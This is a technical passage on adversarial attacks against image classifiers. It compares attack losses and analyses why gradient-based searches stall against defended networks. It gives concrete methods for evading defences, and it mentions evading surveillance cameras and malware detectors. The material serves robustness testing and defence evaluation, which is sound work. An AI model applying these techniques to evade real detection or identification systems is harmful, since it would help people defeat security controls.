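The untargeted attack sets k to the true class and lowers Ω, while the targeted attack sets k to the class the attacker wants and raises Ω. An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a surveillance camera to misidentify them as anyone else, but impersonating a particular person requires a targeted attack.

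On the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the untargeted attack starts with Ω at 2 and must lower it below zero. A targeted attack on the third class starts with Ω at −4 and must raise it above zero, which will often take a larger change to the input.

A targeted attack may succeed where an untargeted one fails. An untargeted attack on the margin reduces the true class's lead over whichever rival currently has the highest score, and the budget may be too small to reach that class. Suppose the attack can change two features by amounts a and b, with a² + b² ≤ 1. The true class leads the second class by 2 − a and the third class by 4 − 5b. The lead over the second class is smaller at the start, so the untargeted attack raises a to 1. The margin is then 1, and no small move within the budget lowers it further. An attack targeting the third class raises b and succeeds once b passes 0.8.

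Testers can therefore try each wrong class in turn and count the input as vulnerable if any attempt works. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

Croce and Hein measured the benefit of targeting by comparing untargeted DLR, run from five random starting points, with a targeted version that aimed for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original input. On data with ten classes, those are all the wrong classes.

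On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models, though never by more than 1.5 percentage points. The targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted one had five, so some of the targeted version's advantage may come from the extra computation.

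The targeted form of DLR needs a different denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z_t is the target's logit. With the original denominator, a target in third place would give −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1 in the example, and it would stay at −1 however the logits changed, as long as their order stayed the same. Including the fourth logit gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, which does change as the target catches up.

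This form compares the target only with the true class. If the target overtakes the true class but a third class has the highest logit, the attack has missed its target. The classifier is still wrong, however, so the attack counts as a success in a robustness test.

### Seven objectives on the same digits

In a minimum-distance attack with a penalty, the loss must also stay in balance with the distance. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses, f₁ to f₇, in targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST network. They used 1,000 random instances and their usual binary search for c.

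The candidates fall into a few families. The function f₁ is the cross-entropy for the target class, although its sign appears reversed in the printed formula. Three others use probabilities:

- f₂ = max(p_other − p_t, 0)
- f₃ = log(1 + exp(p_other − p_t)) − log 2
- f₄ = max(0.5 − p_t, 0)

where p_t is the target's probability and p_other is the highest probability among the remaining classes. The functions f₆ and f₇ have the same form as f₂ and f₃ but use logits.

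The printed formula for f₅, −log(2p_t − 2), is undefined because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the quantity inside the logarithm is never positive. The results for f₅ must have come from a different formula.

The table shows the success rate and the average l2 distance of the successful attacks, for randomly chosen target classes. Carlini and Wagner also compared ways of keeping pixel values valid. A change of variables writes each pixel as a function whose output is always valid, while projection clips the pixels after each step.

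| Objective | Based on | Change of variables | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy | 4.35, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| f₂ | probability margin | 3.22, 44% | 15.06, 74% |
| f₃ | smoothed probability margin | 3.47, 44% | 15.84, 74% |
| f₄ | target's probability | 4.03, 55% | 7.60, 71% |
| f₅ | unclear | 3.58, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| f₆ | logit margin | 3.47, 100% | 3.41, 100% |
| f₇ | smoothed logit margin | 3.53, 100% | 3.43, 100% |

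The logit margin f₆ did best and became the basis of their attack. The 3.22 for f₂ is lower than the 3.47 for f₆, but it covers only the 44% of cases in which f₂ succeeded, which were probably the easier ones. With the change of variables, f₆ still succeeded every time on the hardest target class of each digit, while f₂ succeeded in 18% of cases, f₃ in 17% and f₄ in 24%.

In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven objectives, cross-entropy succeeded every time, with changes 20% to 25% larger than those of f₆ in the table. The objectives that failed were f₂, f₃ and f₄. These results don't match the paper's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven.

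They attribute the poor results to the constant c, which has to be large enough to move the input but small enough that the distance still affects the result. A single value of c works only if the loss and the distance stay roughly in proportion throughout the search.

No single value of c works for the whole search when the loss uses probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start and then becomes steep. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, near the original image and ½ at the nearest adversarial example. To make any progress at first, c has to be about a million, which is far too large for the rest of the search. The average c in their attack with f₄ was 10⁶.

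They apply this explanation to both f₁ and f₄, but it fits only f₄. If the target has a probability of one in a million, a small increase in its logit changes f₄ by only about a millionth of that increase. The same increase changes f₁, the cross-entropy loss, by almost the full amount, because the logarithm cancels the flatness of the softmax at low probabilities. This agrees with the table, where cross-entropy always succeeded and f₄ often failed.

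The failure of f₂ is more puzzling, because Xie and colleagues later succeeded with essentially the same probability margin. Their attack works within a fixed budget and uses only the sign of the gradient, so it has no constant c to balance and a small gradient does not slow it down. They also tested networks trained to resist attacks, whose probabilities tend to be less extreme than those of an ordinary digit classifier. No experiment has distinguished between these two explanations, but the 2016 result is a good reason to avoid probability-based margins in the penalty form.

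### What each loss does past the boundary

Once a targeted attack has succeeded, its loss determines whether it keeps increasing the target class's lead. The table shows how strongly each loss still pushes the target's logit up as that lead grows, assuming the target has a single rival class.

| Target's lead | Cross-entropy | Logit margin, clamped at κ = 5 | Plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
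| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1 |

The gradient of targeted cross-entropy with respect to the logits shrinks gradually as the target's probability approaches 1, while the gradient of the clamped margin drops to zero once the margin reaches κ. The plain logit loss, −z_t, has a constant gradient with respect to the target's logit, so it keeps pushing that logit up, but it doesn't stop the other logits from rising too.

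The gradient of untargeted DLR is also zero when the true class has fallen to third place, because the numerator and denominator are then equal in size and the loss stays at exactly 1. The attack has already succeeded by then, so this does not affect robust accuracy, but it makes DLR a poor choice for producing confident mistakes.

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues tested how these differences affect an attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They used each of four methods to make 1,000 targeted adversarial examples from ImageNet pictures. To compare the losses fairly, they scaled every step so its absolute changes added up to the same total.

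Cross-entropy needed the fewest steps to change the label, 55 on average. The plain logit loss took 80, and a two-class margin with κ set to 20 took 95. Cross-entropy also reached the target with the smallest l2 change. While the classifier is confident in the original class, targeted cross-entropy pushes that class's logit down and the target's logit up at nearly full strength, whereas the plain logit loss only pushes the target's logit up.

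Past the boundary the order reversed. The target's logit levelled off under cross-entropy but kept rising under the logit losses.

Using only the sign of the cross-entropy gradient took 116 steps, the most of any method. It had been the fastest, at 80 steps, when every method used the same multiplier, because its steps were much larger than the other methods'. Sign steps change every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when the sum of the changes is fixed but makes full use of a limit on each pixel, so this result does not count against them under an l∞ budget.

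The slowest loss took about 3% longer than the fastest for the same number of steps, so computing time was not a reason to prefer one over another.

Cross-entropy's fading gradient matters most when adversarial examples have to transfer to another model. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tracked the logits of 50 targeted examples during an attack on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target logit's lead rose quickly and then stopped growing, and later steps lowered all the largest logits together.

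To fix this, they divide the logits by a constant T before computing cross-entropy. If the gradient fades at a logit lead of 6 without this change, it fades at a lead of 30 with T = 5. As T grows, the gradient's direction approaches that of the plain logit loss.

The attacks ran for 300 steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an l∞ budget of 16 grey levels. The table shows how often three other networks assigned the chosen class to pictures attacked using ResNet-50.

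| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Plain logit | 71.8% | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 11.6% |

The first two losses were much closer on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps, at 27.0% and 31.4%. Cross-entropy improved little after step 100, while the plain logit loss kept improving.

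The target class also made a large difference. When the target was the class the classifier already ranked second, attacks using cross-entropy transferred 77.4% of the time and those using the plain logit loss 83.7%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the rates were 7.0% and 52.4%.

The best T depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, transfer was 0.3% for cross-entropy, 7.8% with T = 5 and 13.9% for the plain logit loss. Matching the plain logit loss on this pair took T = 20.

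These results help show whether a larger margin or a larger perturbation improves transfer, which the 2016 experiments on κ left open. Weng and colleagues gave every loss the same budget, and the losses that kept increasing the margin transferred better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each loss also changes the search direction, and attacks with the same l∞ budget can still differ in l2 distance.

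### Results on defended classifiers

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget depends only on whether an attack crosses the decision boundary, not on how far past it the attack goes. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Croce and Hein compared three untargeted losses on 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. They tested each loss with ordinary PGD and with Auto-PGD (APGD), their variant that reduces the step size when progress slows.

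| Search | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard PGD (with momentum) | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to either of the others lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while changing the search lowered it by less than 2 points. For l2 attacks, the losses differed only marginally.

Cross-entropy fails far more severely on some networks than the averages show. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD measured a robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. On many other networks the two losses gave similar results, and cross-entropy was sometimes slightly stronger. For example, on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.75% with cross-entropy and 46.03% with untargeted DLR.

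DLR and the logit margin performed similarly on most networks. On individual models, the logit margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so Croce and Hein consider DLR more stable.

Randomised defences were an exception. These add random variation to the classifier, so the attack averages its gradient over repeated evaluations. Cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than DLR in all nine tests of these defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

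These figures describe defences published by 2020, many of which had serious flaws. Xie and colleagues tested 29 stronger networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every network, with both PGD and APGD. The improvement over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to about 1.6 points, and averaged about 1.2 points on ImageNet.

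The older ranking of the losses only partly held. With plain PGD, cross-entropy produced stronger attacks than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks.

The probability margin was not the strongest loss in that study either. Xie and colleagues also tested MIFPE, a loss that *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes as a way to limit the effect of rounding errors. With plain PGD, MIFPE gave lower robust accuracy than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks, usually by about half a point, but its robust accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the remaining network. A method that alternates between losses during the search beat the probability margin on the same 28 networks.

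A new loss can also add less when the search is better. Xie and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the probability margin in an existing two-stage attack. The first stage optimises the term for only one of the two classes in the margin, and the second optimises the full margin. Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.55 points. The choice of loss matters much less on these networks, where the main losses already give results within a few points of each other, than it did on the flawed defences of 2020.

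Cross-entropy still fails badly on some recent models. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one model's robust accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning and with an l∞ budget of 255/255. With a budget that large, the failure must lie with the attack. The study then switched to a "modified DLR" loss, whose printed formula has no denominator and is therefore the ordinary logit margin.

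Many testers run the attack with more than one loss instead of choosing one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, evaluates its models with both the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD, but cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation.

### Matching the loss to the test

To measure robust accuracy at a fixed budget on a classifier with several classes, a tester should run cross-entropy and at least one margin loss, and count an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. DLR is the safer margin loss when the logits may be unusually large. Targeted runs are worth the computation when there are few classes, or when the untargeted losses give different results. The probability margin and MIFPE are useful additions for networks that already withstand the standard attacks, where a one-point difference can change a ranking.

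A two-class classifier has no third logit, so the DLR loss can't be used. The obvious choice is to lower the discriminant function g directly, which avoids the flat regions of the softmax.

For a minimum-distance attack with a penalty, the clamped logit margin is the best-supported loss. Cross-entropy is usable but tends to produce more distant adversarial examples.

Cross-entropy is the loss to try first against randomised defences, with the gradient averaged over several evaluations. For targeted attacks that must transfer to an unknown model, the plain logit loss or cross-entropy with divided logits works much better than ordinary cross-entropy, provided the attack runs for at least a hundred steps.

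These recommendations assume that the classifier must assign every input to one of its known classes. If it can also reject an input, a negative margin no longer guarantees a successful evasion, so the objective has to include the rejection rule.

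## Why the optimisation stalls

An attack with a suitable loss can still fail because the search stalls, meaning it stops making progress even though an adversarial example exists within the constraints. The gradient may be zero, too small to move the input, or misleading. The search can also follow an accurate gradient into a region with no adversarial examples. These failures all make the measured robust accuracy too high, but they have different remedies, so a tester has to identify which one occurred.

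### Saturation

A classifier saturates when it is so confident that its softmax probabilities are practically 0 and 1. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds that of its only rival by 120. The rival's probability, p_r, is then e⁻¹²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Single precision, the 32-bit number format common in deep learning, has no positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p_r as zero. It also rounds the true class's probability, p_y, to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient weights the rival's logit by p_r and the true class's logit by 1 − p_y. Both weights are now zero, so neither this update nor any later one changes the input.

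Dividing the logits by ten before computing the loss leaves the classifier's labels unchanged but reduces the gap between the top logit and the rival class's logit from 120 to 12. The rival class's probability rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which single precision can represent, so the gradient is no longer zero.

Part of the gradient becomes zero at much smaller leads. The table gives the approximate lead over a single rival at which ordinary rounding turns each weight into zero.

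| Number format | 1 − p_y becomes zero | p_r becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 17 | 104 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 37 | 745 |

When the true class's lead over the rival is between these two values, the attack keeps changing the input in a direction that raises the rival's logit, but it no longer accounts for the need to lower the true class's logit.

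Complete saturation is easy to see because most entries of the input gradient are exactly zero. Taking the sign of the gradient does not help, since those entries stay zero. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published the year before, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy each time. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits alone made the same attack far more effective.

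Saturation can also come from how a defence is coded. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of each substantially below what had been claimed. One defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code. Its implementation squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax, and then took another logarithm to compute cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this chain was numerically unstable, so they removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched to the logit margin. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if any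 point along its path was misclassified.

The developers' own results included a warning sign, which was nearly 40% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5, large enough to turn every picture the same grey.

Rescaling the logits is sometimes not enough. Another of the thirteen defences compares an image's features with a fixed centre for each class and chooses the nearest centre. Its logits are negative distances, with the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing them by a large constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

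### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation. During training, the defence divides the network's logits by a large constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, but it removes this division when the network is in use. The network learns to produce logits that are a sensible size after the division, so without it they are far too large. This explains the very large logits Carlini and Wagner measured on a distilled network.

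In a re-evaluation published in 2022, Pintor and colleagues repeated the original type of test on 100 MNIST digits and obtained a robust accuracy of 95%. They also attacked ten digits with no limit on the size of the change, and all ten attacks failed. An unlimited attack can turn a digit into any other image, including a real example of another class, so these attacks must have failed because of the search.

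When the attack used the logits directly instead of the softmax output, the distilled network's robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, robust accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, a loss computed from the logits. A better search therefore helps little when the loss has no gradient. The network had almost no robustness at this budget, and the original 95% reflected the attack's failure.

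### Rescaling the logits at every step

A fixed divisor may not suit every input. The MIFPE loss instead divides the logits at each step by the current gap between the two largest, so that the rescaled gap is always 1, and then computes cross-entropy. The gradient computation treats the divisor as a constant.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* asks in 2025 whether 1 is the best gap. Its argument is that rounding introduces an error of limited size, so the relative error is smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. With two classes, an original gap Δ and a rescaled gap t, the weight on that part is

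(t/Δ) · 1/(1 + eᵗ)

The first factor comes from multiplying the logits by t/Δ, and the second is the rival's probability after rescaling. For a gap of 120, rescaling with the best t, roughly 1.28, raises the weight from about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ to about 0.0023. Setting t to 1 gives a weight only about 3% lower. With more classes, the best t depends on all the logits, so the improved loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes it at every step.

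The paper tested these losses with 100 steps of PGD. Atzmon and colleagues' neural level sets defence classifies 81.30% of untouched images correctly. Its robust accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the loss avoided saturation.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| MIFPE, gap of 1 | 40.15% |
| T-MIFPE, best gap | 40.12% |
| Logit margin | 40.07% |
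| AutoAttack, at least 4,900 steps | 39.77% |

On every other network in the study, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by less than four percentage points compared with cross-entropy, and on one MNIST network it left robust accuracy 0.01 points higher. The paper also attributes these smaller gains to floating-point error, but this is less convincing. The logit margin avoids the problem entirely because it involves no exponentials, yet it was a weaker attack than T-MIFPE on every network except the saturated one. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, robust accuracy was 67.96% under cross-entropy, 66.70% under the margin and 65.95% under T-MIFPE. Rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes, which may account for much of the difference on networks that are not saturated.

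### A gradient too small for the step

A gradient can be accurate and still be too small to move the input. Tramèr and colleagues found an example in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 defence by Hu and colleagues. The defence rejects an input if random noise changes the predicted probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label.

The developers had tested their defence with projected gradient descent. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the logit margin. Tramèr and colleagues usually see the two losses differ by a few percentage points at most, so they read the code. They found that it multiplied the raw gradient by the step size, without taking the gradient's sign or rescaling it to a fixed length.

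The length of the cross-entropy gradient, and so the size of each step, depended on the classifier's confidence. The length was often 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier was confident, and could be as large as 1 when the top two classes were almost tied. With a multiplier of 0.01, a gradient entry of 10⁻⁵ moves a pixel by 10⁻⁷ per step, so moving it by the full budget of 0.1 would take a million steps, compared with ten sign steps of 0.01. The length of the logit margin's gradient usually varied by no more than a factor of ten, so one multiplier could work for the whole search.

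The defence used the same unnormalised attack to count the steps to the boundary, so its step count depended on the size of the gradient as well as the distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with sign steps.

Pintor and colleagues later retested one detector from this defence. They measured a robust accuracy of 77% with 50 unnormalised steps and 1% with 100 normalised steps. They changed both the number of steps and the normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. APGD with cross-entropy, which also normalises its steps, reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

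A tester can detect the problem by checking how far the attack has moved the input. If the input has moved only a tiny fraction of the allowed distance and is still classified correctly, the attack probably needs larger steps. Normalising the gradient fixes this unless the gradient's entries have already rounded to zero.

### When one term of the margin dominates

The logit margin avoids saturation, but its gradient can point the wrong way. The gradient combines two terms, one that lowers the true class's logit and one that raises the rival's. When these terms call for opposite changes to the input and one is much stronger, the stronger one sets the direction, even if only the weaker one leads to a misclassification (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Imbalanced Gradients*).

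Suppose an input has one feature, which starts at x = 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. The table gives the two logits at five points, and each logit is linear between neighbouring points.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class's logit | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival's logit | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin | −1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving right from x = 0 lowers the true class's logit by 1 per unit and the rival's by 0.5, so the margin between them falls. An attack that minimises this margin therefore moves right, and it stalls at a margin of 1.5. An attack that only maximises the rival's logit moves left and succeeds at about x = −1.7, although the margin rises on the way.

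In an image, this conflict can occur at each pixel separately. Ma and colleagues measure it by grouping the pixels where the two terms conflict by which term is stronger. They add up the size of the margin's gradient over each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't predict how much an attack has overestimated robustness, partly because the ratio changes during the attack.

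They also ran 20-step PGD attacks using each term alone as the loss. On a network with standard adversarial training, which trains on adversarial examples, the full margin was more effective than either term. On four networks with highly imbalanced gradients, raising the rival's logit alone worked better than the full margin. This test is practical because it only requires rerunning the attack with part of its loss removed.

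### Attacking the terms separately

The margin decomposition attack uses this observation. In the first 20 of its 100 steps, it optimises only one term of the margin, raising the rival class's logit on one restart and lowering the true class's logit on the next. It then optimises the full margin for the remaining 80 steps. Both stages start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and gradually reduce it to zero.

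Ma and colleagues compared it with existing attacks on 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy on the four with the clearest imbalance. The ODI attack follows a random combination of the logits for its first two steps.

| Defence | PGD | ODI | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
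| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

Margin decomposition gave lower robust accuracy than the best other single untargeted attack on all 17 networks, with a gap of more than two points on six of them. Part of the improvement may come from its large early steps, which also helped in separate tests, so the test of each term alone is better evidence that the imbalance itself is a problem.

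AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy further on these networks because it combines several attacks and targets individual classes. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with versions of margin decomposition, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.40 points, and on two networks it rose slightly. Margin decomposition is therefore mainly useful as a strong single attack, and a tester who already runs AutoAttack is likely to gain little by adding it.

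On the adversarial interpolation network, aiming the ordinary margin at each wrong class left robust accuracy at 66.30%, while targeted DLR lowered it to 37.53% and targeted margin decomposition to 37.54%. DLR can evidently avoid some of the same stalls as margin decomposition, though the study doesn't establish why.

Every defence in the table except sensible training uses label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues identify as a cause of imbalance. Label smoothing trains a network to give the true class less than full probability and to share the rest evenly among the other classes. Ma and colleagues think this makes the wrong classes' logits respond less to changes in the input. To test this, they trained networks with and without label smoothing.

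| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing did not make the adversarially trained network more robust to the stronger attack, although it raised the robustness measured with PGD by almost six points.

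Common checks for a broken gradient don't detect this problem. On the four highly imbalanced networks, PGD beat a single-step attack and always succeeded with an unlimited budget, as it should on a classifier with working gradients. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples. SPSA, which estimates the slope from the classifier's scores without using its gradients, did no better than PGD. The two-stage losses raised SPSA's success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points on three of these networks, so the difficulty must come largely from the shape of the margin.

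### Flat regions far from the data

Training fits a classifier to its training samples and has little effect on its scores elsewhere. Far from the data, the scores may level off or slope in a direction unrelated to the classes. An attack that follows the gradient can end up in such a region while the classifier still gives the original label.

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel shows this clearly, because its score depends on similarity to stored samples and the similarity vanishes with distance. Take one malicious sample at 0 and one legitimate sample at 4, with

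g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 4)²) + 0.1

where the input is malicious if g is zero or more. The attack starts at x = −0.5 and can move by up to 5 in either direction.

| x | g(x) | Slope | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (start) | 0.88 | 0.78 | malicious |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | malicious |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | malicious |
| −3 | 0.1001 | 0.0007 | malicious |
| 4 | −0.90 | almost 0 | legitimate |

The start is slightly to the left of the malicious sample, so g falls fastest to the left. The attack moves away from both samples, and g settles at 0.1. The boundary is about 3 units to the right of the start, well within the budget, but reaching it requires passing over the peak near 0. Normalising the steps does not help, because the attack then moves left at full speed.

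If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the classifier would label everything far from the data legitimate. An attack following the same path would then evade the classifier with an input unlike any legitimate sample.

Pintor and colleagues found such flat scores in a defence that uses Gaussian-kernel support vector machines. Away from the training data, the classes' scores were low and almost equal, which made DLR's denominator extremely small. Robust accuracy under APGD was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. DLR handles very large logits well but is a poor choice when the leading scores are almost identical.

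The search can also get stuck on deep networks. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with no limit on the change against six other robust image classifiers, using ten images for each. It failed on all ten images for one network and on two to five for each of the others, although an unlimited attack could in principle reach pictures of every class. They conclude that the published robustness of these networks may be unreliable. The evidence is limited by the small samples and by how APGD sets its steps. Its first step is twice the budget, so an unlimited run explores extreme images first and may get stuck where an attack with a budget of 8/255 would never reach.

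One response is to add a density term to the objective, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013, so that the search stays near known samples of the desired class.

### Missing and noisy gradients

The gradient can be zero even when the score changes over larger distances. If a classifier rounds its logits to a very fine grid, for example, the score stays constant within each tiny interval, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random components instead make the gradient vary each time the attack computes it.

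Simple measurements can distinguish these cases. If two gradients computed at the same point differ, the classifier is randomised. If the gradient is zero but the score changes when the tester moves the input a short distance, some component is not differentiable. The region is flat only if the score also stays nearly constant over distances comparable to the perturbation budget.

If a classifier has a non-differentiable component, testers can use the real component to compute the scores and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. JPEG compression returns a picture similar to its input, so the approximation can pass the gradient through unchanged. Pintor and colleagues tried this on a defence that combined input compression with another layer that distorts gradients. An attack transferred from the undefended network left robust accuracy at 74%. With the substitution and a maximum-confidence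 attack, they reduced it to 1%.

Some networks have a gradient that is correct at each point but doesn't predict how the score changes even a short distance away. *k-Winners Take All*, a defence from 2020, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. When Tramèr and colleagues moved an input by up to 0.1% of the pixel range, the score jumped repeatedly between flat levels. PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance, even after 400 steps.

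They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each step, which gives the slope of a smoothed version of the loss. The random changes had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on an ordinarily trained network and 0.16% on an adversarially trained one, compared with the 13.1% and 50.0% that the developers had claimed. The method needs a lot of computation, at two million gradients per image, although Pintor and colleagues cut accuracy from 67% to 9% by averaging over only 2,000 points.

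Attacks on random defences also require averaging, and it has to happen during the search, because averaging the results of failed attacks does not correct the poor directions they followed. A defence called *Mixup Inference* blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its developers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting changes, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each step's gradient through the whole blending procedure, using as many random images as the defence did. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the undefended network.

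A classifier may be random and also lack a usable gradient. *ME-Net* deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image with a procedure that has no usable gradient. On a normally trained network, an attack that passed the gradient straight through this preprocessing left accuracy at 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions reduced accuracy to 15%. An attack that used a closer approximation, following the gradient through the deletions, was slightly less effective.

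### Comparing general remedies

A tester who doesn't yet know why an attack has stalled can try several changes to the search. Their usefulness depends on the cause.

| Remedy | Most useful for | Little help with |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised steps | small but accurate gradients | zero or misleading gradients |
| Random restarts | a poor starting point | saturation throughout the budget |
| Switching losses | imbalanced gradients | random or missing gradients |
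| Starting in another class | flat regions around the original | random classifiers |

Restarts work when a reasonable share of starting points lead to a misclassification. In the Gaussian-kernel example, the permitted range runs from −5.5 to 4.5, and descent succeeds from any point to the right of the peak. A uniformly random start therefore has a 45% chance of success, and five starts all fail only about 5% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixels, the share of starting points that succeed can be far smaller.

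Ma and colleagues showed that restarts can do little against imbalanced gradients. A search that keeps following a misleading loss tends to fail the same way each time. On 1,000 images, they gave PGD 100 restarts of 400 steps each. Robust accuracy on the adversarial interpolation network fell from 72.48% to 70.70%, still far above the 45.07% measured with margin decomposition on the full test set. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made the attack slightly weaker, with robust accuracy at 73.25%.

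Changing the loss during the run addresses that mistake, but the order of the stages matters. On the same network, margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 45.18 points from its value on clean images, compared with 44.53 points without the second stage and 43.17 with the stages reversed. The separate terms help the attack find a good region, where it then optimises the full margin.

Adjusting the step size can also help a stalled search. APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has not improved since the last check. After each reduction it returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein tried PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, and it levelled off at a lower loss than APGD every time. In their wider comparison, plain PGD with a constant step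 of twice the budget sometimes did better than APGD, mainly against defences with unreliable gradients. Very large steps may carry the input past small local maxima where smaller steps would get stuck.

Brendel and colleagues published a different kind of attack in 2019. It starts from an input that the classifier already assigns to another class, moves to the decision boundary, and follows the boundary toward the original input. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's local direction. The top two logits are equal at the boundary, so a large logit lead cannot mask the gradient there. In the Gaussian-kernel example, a search moving left from the legitimate sample at 4 reaches the boundary at about 2.5 without entering the flat region on the other side.

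Tramèr and colleagues used this boundary-following attack on an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other. At an l∞ budget of 0.01, a well-tuned PGD attack reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeating it three times reduced it to 7%. The remaining images seemed difficult for PGD. Twenty steps of the boundary-following attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repetitions on the images still classified correctly reduced it to 0%.

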